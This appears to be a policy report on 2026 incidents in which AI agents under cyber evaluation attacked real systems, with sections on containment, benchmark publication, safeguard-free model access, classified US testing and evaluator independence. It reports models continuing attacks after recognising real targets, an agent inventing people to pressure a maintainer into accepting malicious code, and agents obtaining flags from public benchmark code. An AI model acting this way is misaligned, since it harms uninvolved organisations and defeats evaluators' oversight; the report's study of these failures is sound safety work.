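OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations in all.

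All six runs were capture-the-flag challenges in an environment operated by Irregular. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so Claude did not have to escape from anything. It mistook the real systems it found for part of the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Who was affected | What the model did when its targets appeared to be real |
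|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A company with the same name as the fictional target, which lost login details and several hundred database rows | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A security company, and other owners of the 15 systems that ran Claude's malicious software | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | A company with a poorly protected web application | Stopped |

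Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but developers now run so many tests that even rare failures can harm someone. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic started its review on 23 July and temporarily halted all its cyber evaluations the same day. The halt removed the danger to outsiders, but Anthropic learned nothing new about its models' attack skills while it lasted. The company has since promised to monitor its tests and check its contractors more closely. It also thinks the models might never have gone online if the instructions had specified which systems were off limits.

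Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. That is a fair description of how the models got online, but it fits Opus 4.7's conduct less well, because the model recognised in all four runs that it was attacking a real system and continued. The newest of the three models behaved best, but Anthropic says three isolated cases are too few to establish a trend.

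### Internet access on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges in late July. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the agents had come close to succeeding and only human vigilance had stopped them. AISI was not monitoring the test itself as it ran, and noticed the activity through its general security monitoring on 28 July, about three days after it began.

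AISI was one of two testing organisations that reported new cases on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was surprised mainly by the set-up, which gave the agents open internet access with the developers' filters switched off. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents had attacked real targets under those conditions. The set-up explains why such attacks were possible, but not why Mythos 5 attempted them in about a fifth of its runs. AISI itself had not expected behaviour this severe.

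AISI's agents may have misbehaved partly because the task was misconfigured in some runs and appeared impossible to solve within the rules. Impossible tasks were also a major factor in OpenAI's incident. But some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI now checks that its tasks are solvable, requires a reason for any internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test.

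Stricter containment makes results harder to interpret. Human attackers use the internet to download tools and look up techniques, so a model without access may score lower than it would in practice. AISI later ran Zero Energy without internet access, which is one reason it regards those results as a minimum. A compromise is to let agents reach only a short list of approved sites through a connection that staff can monitor.

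Three US agencies recommended this arrangement in October 2026: the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes their ten voluntary practices. The agencies advise evaluators to expect that AI agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. They also recommend outside auditors and a risk assessment before each set of runs, and say the runs should start only once the organisation's leaders are satisfied. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes their advice to confirm containment after an incident before agents resume work. OpenAI had resumed its tests in July without knowing how far the agents had got.

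### Should the tests be public?

The best argument for publishing security tests is that outsiders find mistakes in them. Because CyberSecEval's scanner and insecure code samples were both public, Peng and colleagues could show that the scanner missed most of the samples. Other researchers, also using public material, discovered that CyberGym can give credit for the wrong flaw. Defenders can also use public tasks to try out their tools and train their staff.

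Publishing a benchmark can contaminate it by putting its answers into training data, and agents with internet access can look up answers they never saw in training. During the July test, some of OpenAI's agents read the ExploitGym paper and its public code and used them to obtain flags without solving the tasks. They also learned that the public version checks whether an agent used the intended flaw, so some kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had a flag. OpenAI's own version did not include this check, and the flag would have earned full marks.

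It is less certain how much public tests help attackers. A list of old flaws adds little to existing public databases. A collection of working exploits would save an attacker more time, especially against organisations that are slow to install updates. The automatic grading may help even more, because developers can train a model on any task that a program can score. Anyone with an open-weight model and enough computing power could therefore use a large public benchmark for building exploits to train a model to carry out attacks. This is an inference from how developers use coding tasks, and it applies less to small benchmarks than to those with hundreds of tasks.

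Evaluators have several ways to publish some of their work and hold back the rest:

- **Private test sets.** The evaluator describes the test but keeps the tasks secret. NIST opened a testing programme in July 2026 that grades models on data nobody else has, as reported by Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. The drawback is that outsiders can't look for faulty tasks of the kind OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.
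- **Delayed release.** Irregular published the design of FrontierCyber first and promised a detailed report on the challenges and results later. A delay protects the test while it is in use, but readers have to take early results on trust.
- **Disclosure to maintainers.** When a model finds a new flaw, the evaluator tells the software's makers privately and publishes the details after they have had time to fix it. OpenAI did this with a flaw its agents had found in the package service.
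- **Summaries without transcripts.** A transcript records everything an agent wrote and did, so it may reveal a victim's name or a method of attack. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the three organisations, promised to release one with some details removed, and planned to give the evaluator METR access to all of them.

The last approach works only if readers trust whoever sees the full record. Anthropic's summary is more credible because it includes facts that reflect badly on the company, such as Opus 4.7 carrying on. But only someone with the transcripts can check whether Anthropic has left out anything worse.

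### Who gets a model without safeguards

Developers remove safeguards to different degrees for testing. In Anthropic's incidents, the models ran without the filters and monitoring used on the public versions, but they had still been through safety training. For some other tests, Anthropic uses "helpful-only" models, which also lack that training. If an evaluator receives a model with only the filters switched off, the model may still refuse some tasks, leading the evaluator to underestimate what it can do.

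Government institutes have some of the best access to models. AISI can switch off developers' filters because it is a trusted testing partner. Contracted companies such as Irregular also test models before release. When OpenAI announced in August that Astra might have reached the Critical level, it promised access to government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" and said it would recommend security controls to outside testers.

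Academics usually have to work with the public version of a model or ask for special access. Dahiya and colleagues had to leave two Claude models out of their study because of refusals. Lee and Brumley could test Mythos Preview only because Anthropic let them. Researchers can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's filters, but those models have tended to lag behind the best closed ones.

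There are good reasons to limit access. A model without safeguards would be valuable to a criminal, and the July incidents happened at organisations with far more security staff than most university departments have. But the limits also give developers a say in who can check their claims.

The law restricts what evaluators can do even when they have the right model. They can install a database or a browser on their own machines and attack that copy, but they need the owner's permission to test somebody else's live system. In June 2026, the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told prosecutors to prioritize cases in which people use AI to get into computers illegally, including cases where they use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. The law is harder to apply when an evaluator's agent attacks a stranger by accident, and The Record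 expected the Hugging Face breach to raise questions about liability.

### The classified US tests

The same executive order gave US agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber skills of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models.

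The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and the White House has not published the framework itself, although it is unclassified. Outsiders therefore can't tell how complete the tests were at the deadline or how good they are.

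Little more became public over the following months. At the end of August, the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether a company took part. The administration later refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

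Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. But she objects that small companies, academics and many of the people who protect important infrastructure can't find out where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. A Semafor columnist, in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, is less worried. He sees the process mainly as a way for the government to learn early what is coming, and doubts that anyone can yet certify a model as safe.

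If the columnist is right, the public loses little by not seeing the tests, but it shouldn't take a completed review as a sign of safety. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes publishing the thresholds and keeping the test methods classified. US export rules for encryption have long worked this way, with a public limit on key length. A cyber threshold is harder to express as one number. A limit based on computing power, for example, would be easy to publish but could miss a small model that is unusually good at attacking. A rough public threshold would still let developers know when to expect a review.

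### Who chooses the examiner

Developers choose many of the tests the public uses to judge their models. OpenAI decided which benchmarks to use for Astra, retired those it considered saturated and built the test with 20 recent flaws. It still reached the inconvenient conclusion that the model had reached its highest risk level. But a developer that wanted a more flattering result would have the same freedom to choose its tests.

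Hiring an outside company only partly solves this problem. Irregular has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and SpecterOps sells its ranges to developers and to the governments that assess them. SpecterOps's claim to be neutral comes from its own advertising. A company that depends on a few large customers has a reason not to upset them, but it also has a reputation to protect, and Irregular did publish its finding that Astra never broke into a fully hardened target.

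Reviews of the July incidents depend heavily on one organisation, METR. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated OpenAI's incident. Anthropic and AISI both planned to have METR review theirs. METR's independence is useful only if it has enough staff for all this work and the organisations it reviews show it everything relevant.

Government institutes don't need developers' money, but they can come under political pressure. The US institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. An Associated Press report from November 2026, published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, found that CAISSI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials said the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office.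 Critics fear that the government could tone down unwelcome findings, while others think the closer connection could bring the center more influence and money. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

An evaluation would be more independent if a public body paid for it, chose the tests and published the results without needing the developer's approval. AISI comes fairly close, since it has published unfavourable findings about Astra and about its own procedures. It still depends on developers to let it test their models with the safeguards off.
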